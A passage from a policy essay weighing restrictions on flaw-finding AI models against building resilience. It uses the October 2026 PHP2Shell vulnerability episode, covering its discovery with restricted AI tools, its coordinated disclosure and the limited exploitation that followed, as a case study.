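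Nonproliferation also gives defenders time to build resilience, and how much that time helps depends on how quickly they make repairs. Suppose a restriction keeps a flaw-finding model away from attackers for six months while defenders use it. If organisations repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 53% of the original number are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. If they repair 30% a month, only 12% are. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably agree, since they describe restrictions as possibly helpful in the short run and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

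One objection is that resilience needs a capable government to fund it, pass laws, get agencies to work together, and warn a small-town hospital about a flaw in its software. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at this and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming. They see this as part of the appeal of extraordinary measures, which a president can often order alone. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, because they will need it for the next technology too. That may well be right, but it is slow, and AI systems change every few months. Bernardi and colleagues note that people took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them.

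The essay counts it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but Anderson's comparison suggests that this is also a drawback. If hospitals and schools pay for the defences and bear the losses when those defences fail, developers have less reason to make their models hard to misuse. Combining resilience with some liability for developers, or a tax to fund the defences, would address this.

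The most serious objection is that some harms, such as deaths in an engineered pandemic, cannot be reversed. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, remedy can then do little, and everything depends on avoidance and defence. They warn that damage left unchecked even briefly can become permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples are all harms that society survived, so they are poor evidence about harms it might not survive. Against those harms, a brittle barrier that gains a year may be worth a good deal, even if its critics are right that it will eventually fail.

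### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, tested both approaches in the autumn of 2026. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a website's server. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did.

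A developer noticed one of the underlying faults in 2024, while repairing something else that an outside audit had found, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could show that an attacker could use it. Each possible repair had drawbacks, the security team decided by consensus, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work on a repair stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

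With AI, a suspicion dating from 2024 became a proven danger in under two weeks. The security company Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. On August 11 it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Older flaw-finding tools had left it to people to prove that a suspected flaw could be exploited.

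For the next ten weeks the defence depended on secrecy. The people who knew prepared repairs and got them to the largest web hosts before the public announcement. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes this as a model of cooperation that broke down at the critical moment. On October 20, identifying numbers for the two flaws began to circulate online, and the repairs came out the next day. Many websites shut down as a precaution. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon had detected an attempted attack four days before the disclosure. Somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

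The mass break-ins that many people feared did not follow. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, as of October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen millions of attempts but no successful attack, although Japanese banks had gone offline. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successes only against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets. One security company had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were used in an attack on a European government agency.

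On October 29, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one company had counted at least six successful attacks. Another company alleged that a Chinese group had combined one of the flaws with another in different software to get into servers affiliated with the US government. A day later, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had taken control of firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks but had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular publishing software. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

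It is unclear whether this was a success for resilience. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the coordinated release worked, but also that everyone was lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit and most attackers could not manage it in time. The low number of known break-ins could reflect good preparation, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, or victims who have not noticed yet. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raises the possibility that the security industry overreacted. If it did, some of the harm came from the response, including the hours that banks and other sites spent offline.

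The episode does not clearly support either side of the argument about nonproliferation. The defenders found the flaws with models that the public could not use, then relied on secrecy, which limits access to information. Both restrictions were temporary, and they were valuable because of what people did while they lasted. The attempt that Amazon detected shows that the secret was already failing before the leak. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about single chokepoints also applies to PHP. Many websites depend on this one piece of software, so the repair could not be spread across many defenders and a small group had to write it.

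That group did not fix everything the first time. On November 19, PHP released repairs for seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). AI also adds to the workload. Since July 1, the security team had published 15 confirmed flaws and reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Whittaker notes that reports keep rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies fail to pay their share.

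Anderson's explanation of careless banks fits this underfunding rather well. The companies that profit from PHP did not have to pay for the harm its flaws might do to other people, so few of them had a reason to fund its maintenance. Making the PHP Foundation liable would achieve nothing, because a small nonprofit could not pay and might close. It makes more sense to hold a company liable if it builds PHP into a product it sells, because it can afford to pay for some of the damage and could reduce its exposure by hiring a few more people to maintain the code.
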